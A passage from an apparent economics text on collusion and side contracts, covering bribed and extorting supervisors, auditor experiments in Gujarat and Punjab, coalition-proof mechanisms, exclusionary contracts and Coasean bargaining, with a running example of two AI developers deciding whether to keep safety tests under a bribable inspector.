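The principal can also reduce what the agent gains by hiding evidence. Suppose the buyer wants up to 10 units, and the supplier's cost is either 4 or 6 per unit. A low-cost supplier that passes for a high-cost one gains 2 on every unit it sells. Hiding the evidence is therefore worth 20 to it if the buyer orders 10 units from suppliers that claim a high cost, but only 12 if she orders 6. This gives her a reason to order fewer units from those suppliers than she wants. Similarly, an employer who cuts workers' bonus for a good report from 100 to 10 also cuts the largest bribe she must worry about from 100 to 10.

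Tirole concludes that organisations can use only limited incentives and will tend to run on impersonal rules. Promotion by seniority, for example, rewards workers without giving them any reason to bribe a foreman. He also concludes that long relationships can be harmful, because they help supervisors and agents keep their secret bargains. This would explain why organisations use outside consultants and some governments rotate their officials.

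Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly as evidence that such coalitions exist. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that managers found it very hard to learn from the foremen what was happening in the workshops. This fits the theory, but organisations may also adopt impersonal rules because they are cheap to run or seem fair.

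### An inspector for the two developers

Suppose an inspector can see whether the developers have kept up their tests, and has hard evidence if they have not. If he reports them, they pay a fine equal to the public's loss, and the principal pays him a reward *w*. If he reports nothing, nobody pays anything. With a reward of 4, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Developers' total | Inspector |
|---|---|---|
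| They hold (C,C) | 6 | 0 |
| They drop the tests (H,H) and he reports it | 10 − 10 = 0 | 4 |
| They drop the tests and pay him *b* for silence | 10 − *b* | *b* |

Developers who have dropped their tests would pay the inspector up to 10 to stay silent, so a principal who wants to be sure of a report must offer the inspector at least 10. But her aim is to keep the developers testing, and a reward of 4 is enough for that. The inspector would then want a bribe of at least 4, which leaves developers who drop their tests with at most 6, the amount they could have had by continuing to test. If the reward is above 4, they do worse by dropping the tests. The principal never has to pay a reward that works, because developers who keep testing give the inspector nothing to report.

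The inspector may not always find the evidence. If he finds it half the time, the developers need to bribe him only half the time, so the reward must be 8 to cost them 4 on average. If he finds it less than 40% of the time, no reward is enough, because the developers would rather pay the fine of 10 than a larger bribe. The principal would then have to set the fine above the public's loss.

Developers who choose their own inspector can also punish him for an honest report by hiring someone else. If their future business is worth 3 to him, a reward of 4 leaves him only 1 better off for reporting them, and a bribe of 1 will keep him quiet. The principal would have to raise the reward to 7 to make reporting worth 4 to him again.

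These calculations assume that the developers approach the inspector after they have dropped their tests. Suppose they approach him first, and he can bind himself to stay silent. If he refuses, they will keep their tests and he will get nothing, so he gains even from a bribe of 1. The developers then keep 9 instead of 6. A larger reward for reporting does not prevent this deal, because he has already committed not to report. The principal cannot tell careful developers from careless ones whose inspector stays silent, so she has to treat them alike, and the three colluders together always gain 4 if the developers drop the tests.

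A lack of trust can stop them. After the developers have dropped the tests, an inspector who expects a bribe of 1 can get 4 by reporting them. The deal therefore needs enforcement, such as a long relationship that the inspector does not want to lose. This is a good reason to replace inspectors often.

### A second auditor

The principal can also check the inspector's work. In 1993, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied a firm that uses an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who does not collude.

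Suppose an honest second auditor checks 20% of the inspector's clean reports. If she finds that the developers dropped their tests, they pay the fine of 10 and the inspector loses a job worth 10 to him. The three colluders then lose an average of 0.2 × (10 + 10) = 4, which equals their total gain from the deal. Checking slightly more often makes the deal unprofitable, even if the principal offers no reward for adverse reports. This holds whether the developers approach the inspector before or after they drop the tests, because the colluders bear the same loss either way.

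The developers could try to bribe the second auditor too. Two corruptible auditors are still better than one if both have the evidence before the developers approach them. The developers must then pay each auditor at least as much as his own reward, so two rewards of 2 deter the developers as well as a single reward of 4.

### Invented evidence

Rewards for adverse reports are dangerous when the inspector can invent evidence. With a reward of 4, he can threaten to accuse careful developers, who would pay up to 10 to avoid the fine. If he demands 7, the developers end up with 6 − 7 = −1 if they hold and 10 − 7 = 3 if they drop the tests. They have to pay him either way, so they are again 4 better off dropping the tests. Without the reward, the inspector would gain nothing by accusing careful developers, but a small bribe would silence him about careless ones.

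*Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) distinguishes the two by their effect on the agent. In bribery, the supervisor takes money for a false report that helps the agent, while in extortion he gets money by threatening to hurt the agent, either by filing a false report or by suppressing a true one. The extortion threat is not credible in the usual models with hard evidence, because the supervisor can hurt a diligent agent only by hiding proof of the agent's work, and he earns nothing for reporting that he found no proof.

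Khalil and colleagues study evidence that the supervisor cannot forge alone but can forge with the agent's help. For example, a driver who has been drinking can give the police officer a clean blood sample from someone else. In their model, the agent either works or shirks. High output is possible only if the agent works, but work does not guarantee it. When output is low, the principal sends the supervisor, who with probability *p* finds out what the agent did and otherwise finds nothing.

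Suppose the principal pays the agent 10 for proof of work. If the supervisor finds nothing, he and the agent can forge that proof and share the 10. To prevent this, the principal must pay the two of them 10 in total when the supervisor reports finding nothing. If the supervisor gets that money, he has a reason to hide genuine proof of work and can extort money from a diligent agent. If the agent gets it, an agent who shirks without being caught earns as much as one who works.

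The principal does better by letting the supervisor and the agent forge the proof. The principal pays nothing for a report that the supervisor found nothing, so the two forge evidence, collect 10 and perhaps take 5 each. The principal pays the same 10 as before, but the agent now gets only 5 when there is no real proof of work. When there is real proof, the agent still gets 10, because the supervisor would earn nothing by hiding it. The bribe therefore penalizes the agent for lacking proof, which gives the agent more reason to work. Extortion would weaken that incentive by taking money from agents who did work, and Khalil and colleagues prove that the principal should never allow it.

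They also prove that the principal should use the supervisor whenever *p* is greater than the probability that work produces a high output. Bribery helps only if the supervisor can keep part of the money. An agent with all the bargaining power would keep the full 10 in both cases.

### What the supervisor does not know

A supervisor can be useful even when he and the agent can invent any report they like, as long as the agent knows something the supervisor does not. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) derives this from the information rents that colluders have to pay one another.

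Suppose again that a supplier's cost is 4 or 6 per unit. The supplier knows which, but the inspector sees only a clue, which the supplier sees too. The buyer orders 5 units from a high-cost supplier if the clue points to a low cost, and 8 if it points to a high cost. She orders less in the first case because the supplier is then more likely to have a low cost, and a larger order at the high price would give a low-cost supplier more reason to lie. A low-cost supplier gains 2 per unit by lying, so the buyer must pay it a rent of 10 in the first case and 16 in the second to keep it honest. When the clue points to a low cost, a low-cost supplier would therefore pay the inspector up to 6 to report the opposite.

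The buyer can offer the inspector 6 whenever he reports a clue pointing to a low cost and the supplier then admits to a low cost. If three-quarters of suppliers with this clue have a low cost, she can charge him 18 in the remaining cases, so that the payments average out to zero.

The inspector would now save 18/4 = 4.5 on average by misreporting the clue whenever the supplier's cost is high. But he must agree on a plan with the supplier before he knows its cost. If he promises to secure an order of 8 units for a high-cost supplier, a low-cost supplier will also claim a high cost unless he pays it 6 more to be honest. This payment costs him 3/4 × 6 = 4.5 on average, so he gains nothing from the plan.

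If the inspector knew the supplier's cost exactly, he would not have to pay the supplier to reveal it, and the two could act as a single party. The buyer would then learn nothing from him, just as she would learn nothing from an inspector whose clue was unrelated to the cost. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues therefore find that the best supervisor is only moderately well informed. This result applies to soft information. In the developers' case, where the evidence was hard, an inspector who found it more often was more helpful.

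The buyer could achieve the same result by contracting only with the inspector and letting him hire the supplier. If the inspector is indifferent to risk, she does as well as if she had seen the clue herself. If he is risk-averse, she must compensate him for sometimes owing 18. This equivalence may not hold generally, since Gorkem Celik found that contracting directly with both parties can be strictly better when the supervisor has a different kind of information.

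### Who has the upper hand

In the model of Faure-Grimaud and colleagues, a supervisor and agent who fail to agree on a side contract each report whatever suits them best. A side contract must therefore benefit both of them, and their relative bargaining power makes no difference to the principal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, instead allow either party to commit to a damaging report if the other refuses the deal. They suggest that people who deal with each other repeatedly might carry out such threats to protect their reputations.

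The supervisor's value to the principal then depends on who has more bargaining power. If the agent has more, the supervisor is worthless to the principal. The agent knows everything the supervisor knows and can use threats to take everything the supervisor would gain, so the supervisor signs whatever the agent wants. If the supervisor has more, he still does not know the agent's exact cost and has to pay for honesty, so the coalition runs into the same difficulty as before. Mookherjee and Tsumagari give conditions under which such a supervisor is valuable to a principal who wants to buy a single item. They advise strengthening supervisors against agents, for example by not letting agents choose who supervises them.

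Khalil and colleagues reach a less extreme conclusion. In their model, a well-informed supervisor remains useful even if the agent has all the bargaining power, because the supervisor cannot forge evidence on his own. Both models suggest that the principal should worry about who appoints the supervisor as well as how much he earns.

### Rewards that the agent cannot see

A principal can also keep part of the coalition uninformed. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, propose varying supervisors' incentives and keeping each supervisor's incentive secret from the agent, who then does not know how large a bribe to offer.

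In their basic model, the supervisor earns a wage and loses it if the principal discovers that he lied. Suppose the principal discovers 20% of lies, but too late to punish the developers. With a wage of 20, the supervisor loses an average of 0.2 × 20 = 4 by lying, so he will not lie for a bribe of less than 4. This wage is just enough to stop the developers from dropping their tests, but the principal has to pay it even when they run them.

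Now suppose she pays 20 to 40% of inspectors and nothing to the rest, and the developers cannot tell which kind they face. They have two sensible options:

- **A tiny bribe.** The unpaid inspectors accept it, but the other 40% report the developers. The fine costs them 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.
- **A bribe of just over 4.** Every inspector accepts it, and the developers again lose their whole gain.

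The average wage falls from 20 to 8, with the same deterrent effect. The principal can do better still by using a whole range of wages. Let *g* be the agent's gain from the offence, *k* the penalty, which must be greater than *g*, and *q* the chance that the principal discovers a lie. Ortner and Chassang show that the cheapest scheme pays wages between 0 and *g*/*q*, and that the share of supervisors who earn *w* or less should be

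*F*(*w*) = (*k* − *g*)/(*k* − *qw*).

Under this scheme, a bribe that only supervisors earning up to *w* would accept leaves the agent with nothing on average, whatever *w* is. In the example, the average wage falls to about 4.7.

New York City once used a simple version of this idea in Operation Ampscam, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor who could not tell an ordinary inspector from a police officer had to either risk arrest or offer a bribe large enough to tempt both.

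Secret incentives are less useful if supervisors already differ in ways that agents cannot see. Suppose some inspectors find lying more distasteful than others. If there are more inspectors at each higher level of distaste, varying the wage makes matters worse, because a wage cut makes more inspectors willing to take a given bribe than an equal raise makes unwilling. If there are fewer inspectors at each higher level, varying the wage helps.

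A principal is unlikely to know which case she is in, and comparing reported offences before and after a policy change can mislead her. Reports may rise because there are more offences or because fewer supervisors take bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest a different test for a principal who already pays a range of wages. She looks at how often supervisors at each wage report offences, and calculates how many reports she would get from a different mix of wages if agents behaved as they do now. If the number would rise, a small move towards that mix reduces crime. Agents will eventually adjust their bribes, so she has to wait for new data before taking another step.

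Keeping supervisors' pay secret is hard in practice. Once agents believe that some supervisors earn a high wage, the principal is tempted to give every supervisor a low one, although a fixed total budget would remove that temptation. Supervisors may also consider unequal pay unfair, in which case the principal can vary how closely she watches them instead. Mookherjee and Tsumagari point out that public bodies commonly have to publish their incentive contracts. Supervisors' own claims about their incentives are less of a problem. Agents cannot rely on these claims, because supervisors with weak incentives want to pass for those with strong ones so that they can demand larger bribes.

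An agent may threaten the supervisor instead of paying him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study agents who can retaliate against a supervisor they believe has reported them. If the principal investigates only after an adverse report, every investigation reveals that the supervisor reported the agent. She can protect him by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not acting on one, although this makes her response to real offences less reliable.

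### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested several of these ideas together in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants had been required to hire private auditors to measure their emissions each year. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

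The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In about half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
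- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched those of the engineers. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of the other plants, whose auditors did not know that anyone would check. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

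The changes cut such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the experimental group, so the improvement did not come just from selecting more honest auditors. About six months after the last audits, the experimental group's pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. The dirtiest plants had reduced theirs the most, which makes sense because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

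The experiment is strong evidence that the same supervisors will report differently if their incentives change, and that agents will then behave differently. It is weaker evidence about which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Mookherjee and Tsumagari see the result as support for their view that supervisors need bargaining power, since the plants could no longer choose their auditors. They also cite a 2011 reform in Italy, where mayors had chosen the auditors of town budgets. After the government began to assign auditors at random, towns collected more property tax and ran larger surpluses, especially where the risk of corruption was high. The Italian result supports their interpretation more directly, but the repeat readings in Gujarat could explain much of the effect there on their own.

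Higher pay alone probably does not explain the result. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than the old practice, but auditors in the experiment received only about 21,000 more. The old rules required auditors to leave a plant after three years, and their failure suggests that rotating supervisors is not enough. Auditors still needed other plants to hire them, and a reputation for leniency helped. AI companies that choose and pay their own evaluators create a similar incentive.

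The researchers avoided the problem of extortion by rewarding auditors for matching a second reading rather than for finding violations. An auditor who carried out a threat to exaggerate a plant's pollution would have risked his bonus. This was possible because someone else could measure the same pollution a few days later. A principal can do the same with safety tests only if the evidence lasts long enough for a second auditor to examine it.

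### Tax collectors in Pakistan

Rewards based on the amount of wrongdoing a supervisor uncovers can have mixed results. In *Tax Farming Redux* (2016), Adnan Khan, Asim Khwaja and Benjamin Olken compared randomly chosen property tax units in Punjab, Pakistan, whose collectors received performance pay, with units that kept the usual salaries. Revenue grew faster where collectors had performance pay, mostly because they began to tax a small number of properties at closer to their true value. Most owners paid no more tax than before but reported paying higher bribes.

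Tirole's constraint explains both effects. Suppose a collector earns 30 for every additional 100 he collects in tax. An owner who owes 100 more than he is paying could once have kept the collector quiet with a small bribe, but must now offer at least 30. Many owners will pay that because it is cheaper than the tax. When the two cannot agree on a bribe, the collector reassesses the property and the government gets its money.

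The government would have to give the collector the full 100 to remove every profitable bribe, because an owner who evades a tax gains all of it. The developers gain only 4 by dropping their tests and face a fine of 10, so a reward well below the fine is enough to deter them.

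## People left out of the coalition or out of the mechanism

When a property owner in Punjab bribes a tax collector, the government loses the tax, but it can change how it pays collectors. Most people who lose from a side contract did not design the mechanism and cannot change it. Some take part in the mechanism but not the coalition, like an honest bidder whose two rivals collude. Others are outside the mechanism, like the taxpayers who paid for Anna and Ben's bridge. A principal can protect honest participants through the messages they send and the payments they receive. People outside the mechanism send no messages, so they need someone to bring them into it or the means to buy protection.

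### Participants outside the coalition

Che and Kim's constant-payoff mechanism protects the principal when every participant may join the coalition. If only some collude, they may take money from the others instead of from the principal. Participants who expect this will stay out of the mechanism or misreport, and then the principal loses too.

Che and Kim deal with such partial coalitions in their third theorem, which assumes independent types and adds two conditions. The principal must be able to name two participants who would belong to any coalition. She must also be able to carry out her preferred decisions with payments that make taking part and reporting honestly worthwhile for each participant whatever the others' types are, not only on average. If both conditions hold, she can get the same payoff as without collusion, however many others join those two.

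Suppose a buyer needs one unit from one of three suppliers, A, B and C, whose costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If all three bid honestly in a second-price auction, she pays 1/2 on average. She suspects A and B of colluding because they are local firms that meet at their trade association, while C comes from elsewhere.

Under Che and Kim's mechanism, the buyer pays 1/2 in total, whatever anyone bids. C faces the rules of an ordinary second-price auction. If C bids lowest, it does the job and receives the lower of the other two bids, so it cannot gain by lying about its cost or lose by taking part. A and B together receive 1/2 minus whatever C gets, divided so that each has the same incentives on average as in the original auction. If the costs of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, C does the job for 0.6, and A and B together pay 0.1.

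C is safe from a loss, but A and B can still take most of its profit. Suppose they know each other's costs and A bids 0.52 instead of 0.6. C then does the job for 0.52, its profit falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the pair saves 0.08. This lie carries no risk for them, but if A bids too low and wins the job, it does 0.6 worth of work for the pair's 0.5, and they lose the same 0.1 as before. The theorem guarantees the buyer her price and C at least what it would get by staying out, which can be less than C would have earned against honest rivals.

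The buyer has to name two colluders because someone must bear the risk from which she and C are protected. Che and Kim note that if her payoff is constant, at least two participants must go without C's kind of protection. If A colludes with C instead, the theorem no longer applies. B shares the risk of C's payment and can count on breaking even only on average, and only when the others are honest. If he suspects A and C of colluding, he may refuse to join.

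Che and Kim leave open what happens when types are correlated. They expect a similar result for coalitions of at least three, but see an obstacle in the bets that let a principal take all the rent, which sometimes make participants lose money. C's guarantee forbids such losses. For a coalition of two, Laffont and Martimort's result suggests that collusion will be costly again. AI developers probably have correlated types, so an honest developer facing two colluding rivals could not rely on Che and Kim's theorem.

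### Majorities and vetoes

A and B cannot vote to abolish C's guarantee. In many agreements, however, a majority can decide everything, including who gets what.

Let Anna, Ben and Carl divide 12 by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole amount. A division is stable if no group could get more for its members by acting alone, and the set of stable divisions is called the core. If the shares are *a*, *b* and *c*, stability requires

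*a* + *b* ≥ 12, *a* + *c* ≥ 12 and *b* + *c* ≥ 12.

Adding the three conditions gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 36, so the shares would have to total at least 18. There are only 12 to divide, so the core is empty. If Anna and Ben agree to take 6 each, Carl can offer Anna 7 and keep 5. Ben can then offer Carl 6, and the counteroffers can continue without end.

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley found the general condition for a core to exist when people can pay one another. In their test, people divide their time among groups, and each group earns in proportion to the time its members spend in it. A stable division exists exactly when no such timetable earns more than everyone could earn together. Here, each person can spend half their time in each of two pairs. The three pairs then earn 6 each, or 18 in total, which is more than all three people can earn together. A stable division would exist if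 each pair could secure no more than 8.

Chander and Wooders (2016), in *The Subgame Perfect Core*, extend the idea to games played in stages. They suggest that when their version of the core is empty, people will play as they would without cooperating. That would not help Carl if Anna and Ben could sign a binding contract before he made his offer. An empty core helps an excluded person bargain only while the others can still change partners.

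Giving each person a veto makes agreements stable, because no pair can take anything without the third. The only remaining condition is that nobody gets less than zero, and every division of the 12 meets it, including one that gives Anna everything. As with Maskin's veto mechanism, Carl cannot end up worse off than with no agreement, but he is not guaranteed a fair share.

The effect of a veto depends on who else has one. If only Anna has a veto, the pairs that can take the prize are Anna with Ben and Anna with Carl. Stability then requires *a* + *b* ≥ 12 and *a* + *c* ≥ 12. Since the three shares add up to 12, Ben and Carl must both get nothing. A veto meant to protect one vulnerable participant can therefore make that participant the most powerful.

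Vetoes also make agreement harder to reach. If 20 parties each have an independent 5% chance of refusing, all of them will agree only 36% of the time. Each party also has a reason to threaten refusal in order to get a larger share.

### Contracts at a newcomer's expense

A veto does not help someone who arrives after the others sign. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1987 how a buyer and a seller can use a contract to take money from a later competitor. Georgiadis works through a numerical version in the teaching notes *Module 8*, and the figures here are multiplied by 100.

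A buyer values a good at 100, and the incumbent seller can make it for 50. A rival may appear later, with a cost equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. Without a contract, a rival whose cost is below 50 makes the sale at a price of 50. This is efficient because the cheaper producer always makes the good.

Now let the buyer and the incumbent agree on a price of 60, with damages of 35 if the buyer goes elsewhere. To win the sale, the rival can charge no more than 25, since 25 + 35 = 60. Their average results change as follows:

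| | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | 37.5 | 40 |
| Incumbent's profit | 12.5 | 16.25 |
| Rival's profit | 12.5 | 3.125 |
| Total | 62.5 | 59.375 |

The buyer and the incumbent gain 6.25 together, while the rival loses 9.375. The difference is waste, because a rival with a cost between 25 and 50 stays out even though it could make the good for less than the incumbent. Georgiadis shows that a cost limit of 25 for entry is best for the pair. A lower limit would take more from each rival that enters but keep too many rivals out. Bolton (1986), in *The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory*, found that such contracts prevent some entry but never all.

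The result depends on the pair keeping to their contract. Suppose a rival with a cost of 30 offers the good for just under 50. The buyer and the incumbent would be better off jointly if they accepted the offer and settled the damages between themselves. A rival that expects this will always ask for about 50, so the contract doesn't reduce its profit. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that renegotiation alone undoes the result, but that excessive damages return if the incumbent can also invest in its production and the rival has market power.

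*Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2016) tested this kind of contract in an experiment. As predicted, when the parties could renegotiate, sellers more often proposed the lowest damages and entrants more often asked for the highest price. But most sellers made more generous offers than the theory predicts, and some money was still extracted from entrants even when renegotiation was possible.

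If entry is expensive and many firms are considering it, a breach penalty makes all of them less likely to try, as *Efficient Exclusion* (2010) points out. The buyer wants one of them to enter, so she has less reason to sign. When there are many small buyers, no single buyer's decision to sign affects whether a rival enters. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) finds that an incumbent can then profitably use fees for leaving to shut out a rival, however efficient, and that consumers gain from a ban on these fees.

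Buyers can also harm one another by signing exclusive contracts. In another of Georgiadis's examples, an incumbent earns a monopoly profit of 9 from each of three buyers if no rival enters, and each buyer loses 12 by paying the monopoly price. A rival will enter only if at least two buyers are free to deal with it, so the incumbent can keep it out by paying two buyers slightly more than 12 each to sign. The incumbent spends about 24, earns 27 and keeps almost 3. The two buyers who signed gain slightly, while the third loses 12 uncompensated.

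The incumbent can do even better by approaching the buyers one at a time. The first buyer knows that if she refuses, the incumbent will pay the other two and she will face the monopoly price anyway, so she signs for almost nothing. The second buyer then knows that if he refuses, the incumbent can afford to pay the third, so he also signs for almost nothing. Together the buyers lose 36 and receive almost no compensation, even though nobody lied or broke a promise.

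### Making refusal costly

The first buyer signs because refusing would leave her no better off. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) shows that the same reasoning applies to takeovers, patent licences, exclusive contracts and many other deals. A principal makes offers to several agents, and each agent's payoff depends on what the others accept. If the principal must persuade every agent to sign, her profit is the total gain minus what the agents would get by refusing. She can therefore raise her profit by making refusal worse for the agents, even if this reduces the total gain.

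Suppose two competing firms earn 10 each, and an inventor owns a new technology. If only one firm gets it, that firm earns 16 and the other earns 2. If both get it, they earn 9 each. The inventor publicly offers each firm a licence for slightly less than 6. Before the fee, buying raises a firm's earnings from 10 to 16 if its rival refuses and from 2 to 9 if its rival buys, so both firms buy and end up with about 3 each after paying. The inventor earns almost 12, even though the technology has reduced the firms' combined earnings before fees from 20 to 18.

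Segal finds that there will be too many deals when deals harm those who refuse them, as here, and too few when they help those who refuse. For example, shareholders who keep their shares during a takeover benefit if the new owner runs the company better, so each would rather let the others sell. These results assume that the total gain depends only on the total amount of trade.

If offers are secret, the inventor cannot credibly promise one firm that its rival will never get the technology. Once the first firm has paid, she can sell to the rival for up to 7, because the rival would earn only 2 without the technology. The first firm foresees this and will not pay for exclusivity. Segal finds that when offers are secret, this inability to commit causes the inefficiency.

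A principal who can make each offer depend on everyone's replies can reach the efficient outcome, but she does it with threats. The inventor promises to license nobody if both firms pay her 8, and to license the other firm if one refuses. A firm would earn 2 if its rival alone had the license and 10 if nobody had it, so each is willing to pay 8. The inventor collects 16 without licensing the technology, and each firm keeps 2, which is less than it had when she sold to both.

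*How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) analyses the sale of a single object that can harm the buyers who don't get it. If a sale to any buyer would harm the others more than it benefits that buyer, the seller earns the most by keeping the object and charging each buyer for not making the sale that buyer fears most. Buyers cannot protect themselves by ignoring the seller, because a sale to someone else would still harm them and they cannot "escape to the moon".

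Their opening example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. It agreed to give up its nuclear weapons and received large payments from the United States and Russia, neither of which wanted the missiles for itself. In 1994 the American payments included $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. As in the model, the countries that feared a sale paid to prevent it. But the United States might also have paid simply because dismantling missiles is expensive and it wanted the work done.

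The two firms could try to protect themselves by jointly refusing to deal with the inventor, which would let each keep its 10. But if one stays away, the other can join and buy the technology for slightly less than 6, which leaves it with slightly more than 10. Their joint refusal is therefore not self-enforcing, and Jehiel and colleagues prove that the seller's mechanism is coalition-proof when buyers cannot pay one another. If buyers can make binding agreements with payments, they can usually do better than under any mechanism the seller could have chosen. However, a seller who knows which agreement to expect can design a mechanism that tempts some buyers to leave it.

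In this case a side contract protects the participants from the principal. It may also help outsiders, depending on how the participants use it. Two governments that agree not to pay a seller may prevent extortion, or they may leave other countries exposed to the sale.

The seller's threats also fail to produce an efficient outcome if each buyer privately knows how much he would harm others by getting the object. That harm does not affect what he is willing to pay, so the seller cannot use prices to discover it. Jehiel and colleagues find that she acts on the average harm instead. Suppose there are two buyers, their values and the harm they would cause are independent, and the average harm is 4. A buyer with the highest possible value, 10, will get the object even if the other would suffer a loss of 12.

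### When the players pay one another

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will deal with such harms themselves. If it is clear who has the right to do what, and bargaining costs nothing, anyone who suffers more from an action than others gain from it can pay them to stop. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, test this claim under ideal conditions, where the players know everything relevant about each other and, before acting, can make binding promises to pay one another amounts that depend on what everyone does.

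In their first example, two people each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits both:

| | Contribute | Don't contribute |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, neither contributes. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, both are willing to contribute, and each ends up with 2. But if the second player's promise stands, the first can do better by instead offering him slightly more than 1 for every contribution either of them makes. It is then best for him to contribute and for her not to, and she ends up with almost 3.

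Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most that player could secure if nobody else could make promises. In this game it is 3 for each player. They prove that in a two-player game, promises can support an outcome only if each player gets at least their solo payoff. The solo payoffs add up to 6, but joint contribution yields a total of only 4, so promises cannot support the efficient outcome. They could if joint contribution gave each player 3, mutual refusal gave each 1, and a lone contributor got 0 while the other got 4. Promises can also destroy an efficient equilibrium that would exist without them.

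The theorem implies that the two AI developers' promises to each other cannot support (C,C). If only one developer could make promises, it would offer its rival slightly more than 1 to drop its tests, and then race. The rival would accept, because it would get only 1 by racing too. The first developer would get 6 and pay out about 1, so its solo payoff is 5. The two solo payoffs total 10, but holding back together yields a total of only 6.

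They can support (H,H), which yields exactly 10. Each developer promises to pay the other 1 if it races while the other has dropped its tests. A developer that races then gets 6 − 1 = 5, no more than it gets by keeping to the deal. The stronger condition that Jackson and Wilkie prove sufficient also holds. Freely offered payments therefore lead the developers to the worst outcome for the public, as binding contracts did in the original game.

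Adding a third player can help, even if that player only makes and receives promises. Jackson and Wilkie prove that with three or more players, promises can support any outcome that gives everyone at least as much as some equilibrium of the original game. If the public can make binding promises, (C,C) qualifies because it gives the three parties 3, 3 and 0, compared with 1, 1 and −6 in the race.

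A third player lets a developer commit to an action. Suppose one developer commits not to race by promising to pay each of the other two parties 100 if it does. If its rival wanted to cancel this commitment, it would have to refund 200 after receiving only 100. With just two players, the rival could return the 100 it received at no net cost.

Under this result, promises make (C,C) possible but don't ensure it, because the race is still an equilibrium. The result also assumes that players make their promises separately. Jackson and Wilkie point out that if all the players but one can act together, they can cancel the remaining player's promises, and the problems of the two-player case return. The public's promises are therefore least reliable when the developers can coordinate against it.

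Coase's reasoning works well in some cases. For example, if a steel mill pollutes a laundry but the laundry does nothing that affects the mill, their promises can support the efficient outcome. According to *Alternate contracts for side payments*, two players can also keep more efficient equilibria if they take turns making offers than if they make them at the same time.

As in Ray and Vohra's theory, "efficient" here means efficient only for the players. Jackson and Wilkie show that promises can support a monopoly price between two firms that compete on price, at their customers' expense, but not the corresponding outcome between two firms that choose quantities.

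### Buying protection

A follower of Coase could reply that outsiders should be brought into the bargain. If a deal harms outsiders more than it benefits its members, the outsiders can afford to pay the members to abandon it. For example, the public could pay the developers slightly more than 4 to keep their tests, and so avoid losing 10.

The public has to pay for tests only if the developers have the right to release untested systems. If the public has the right to insist on tests, the developers cannot afford to buy its permission to skip them. The tests go ahead in both cases, as Coase predicted, but whichever side lacks the right bears the cost.

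Who holds the rights also affects what people do before they bargain. Developers who expect the public to pay for restraint have a reason to make their threat more credible or more frightening, like the inventor who charges firms for not licensing her technology. New firms may enter the business just to be paid to leave. If developers must instead pay for the harm they do, they gain nothing by threatening more.

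Outsiders must also have the money. If the public can raise only 3, it cannot match the developers' gain of 4, even though it stands to lose 10. People not yet born cannot pay at all, and poor people can offer little even to prevent a disaster. A bargain reflects the harm to them only as far as they, or others on their behalf, can pay to avoid it. Giving outsiders the right to refuse solves much of this problem because they then need no money to keep their protection, though a poor person may sell that right cheaply.

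Finally, the outsiders must organise. Suppose 1,000 members of the public would each lose 0.01, and they need to raise 4. An equal share would be 0.004, which is less than each would lose. An organiser could cancel the plan unless everyone agrees to pay, so that nobody can leave the cost to the others. But if each reply has a 1% chance of getting lost, all 1,000 will arrive only about once in 23,000 attempts.

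The organiser could settle for 980 replies, which would almost always arrive if everyone sent one. Each person's reply would then decide the result only about once in 500 times. A person who didn't reply would save 0.004 and increase her expected loss by only about 0.00002. If everyone reasons this way, nobody replies. Segal proves more generally that, as the number of agents grows, even a small chance of error makes each agent's decision irrelevant to the outcome, as long as the expected number of errors also grows. The two developers don't have this problem, because each knows that the deal fails without its participation.

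A government can overcome the problem by raising the money through taxes and bargaining on everyone's behalf. But the developers then need to win over only the few officials who do the bargaining.

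## When the operator of the mechanism joins the side deal

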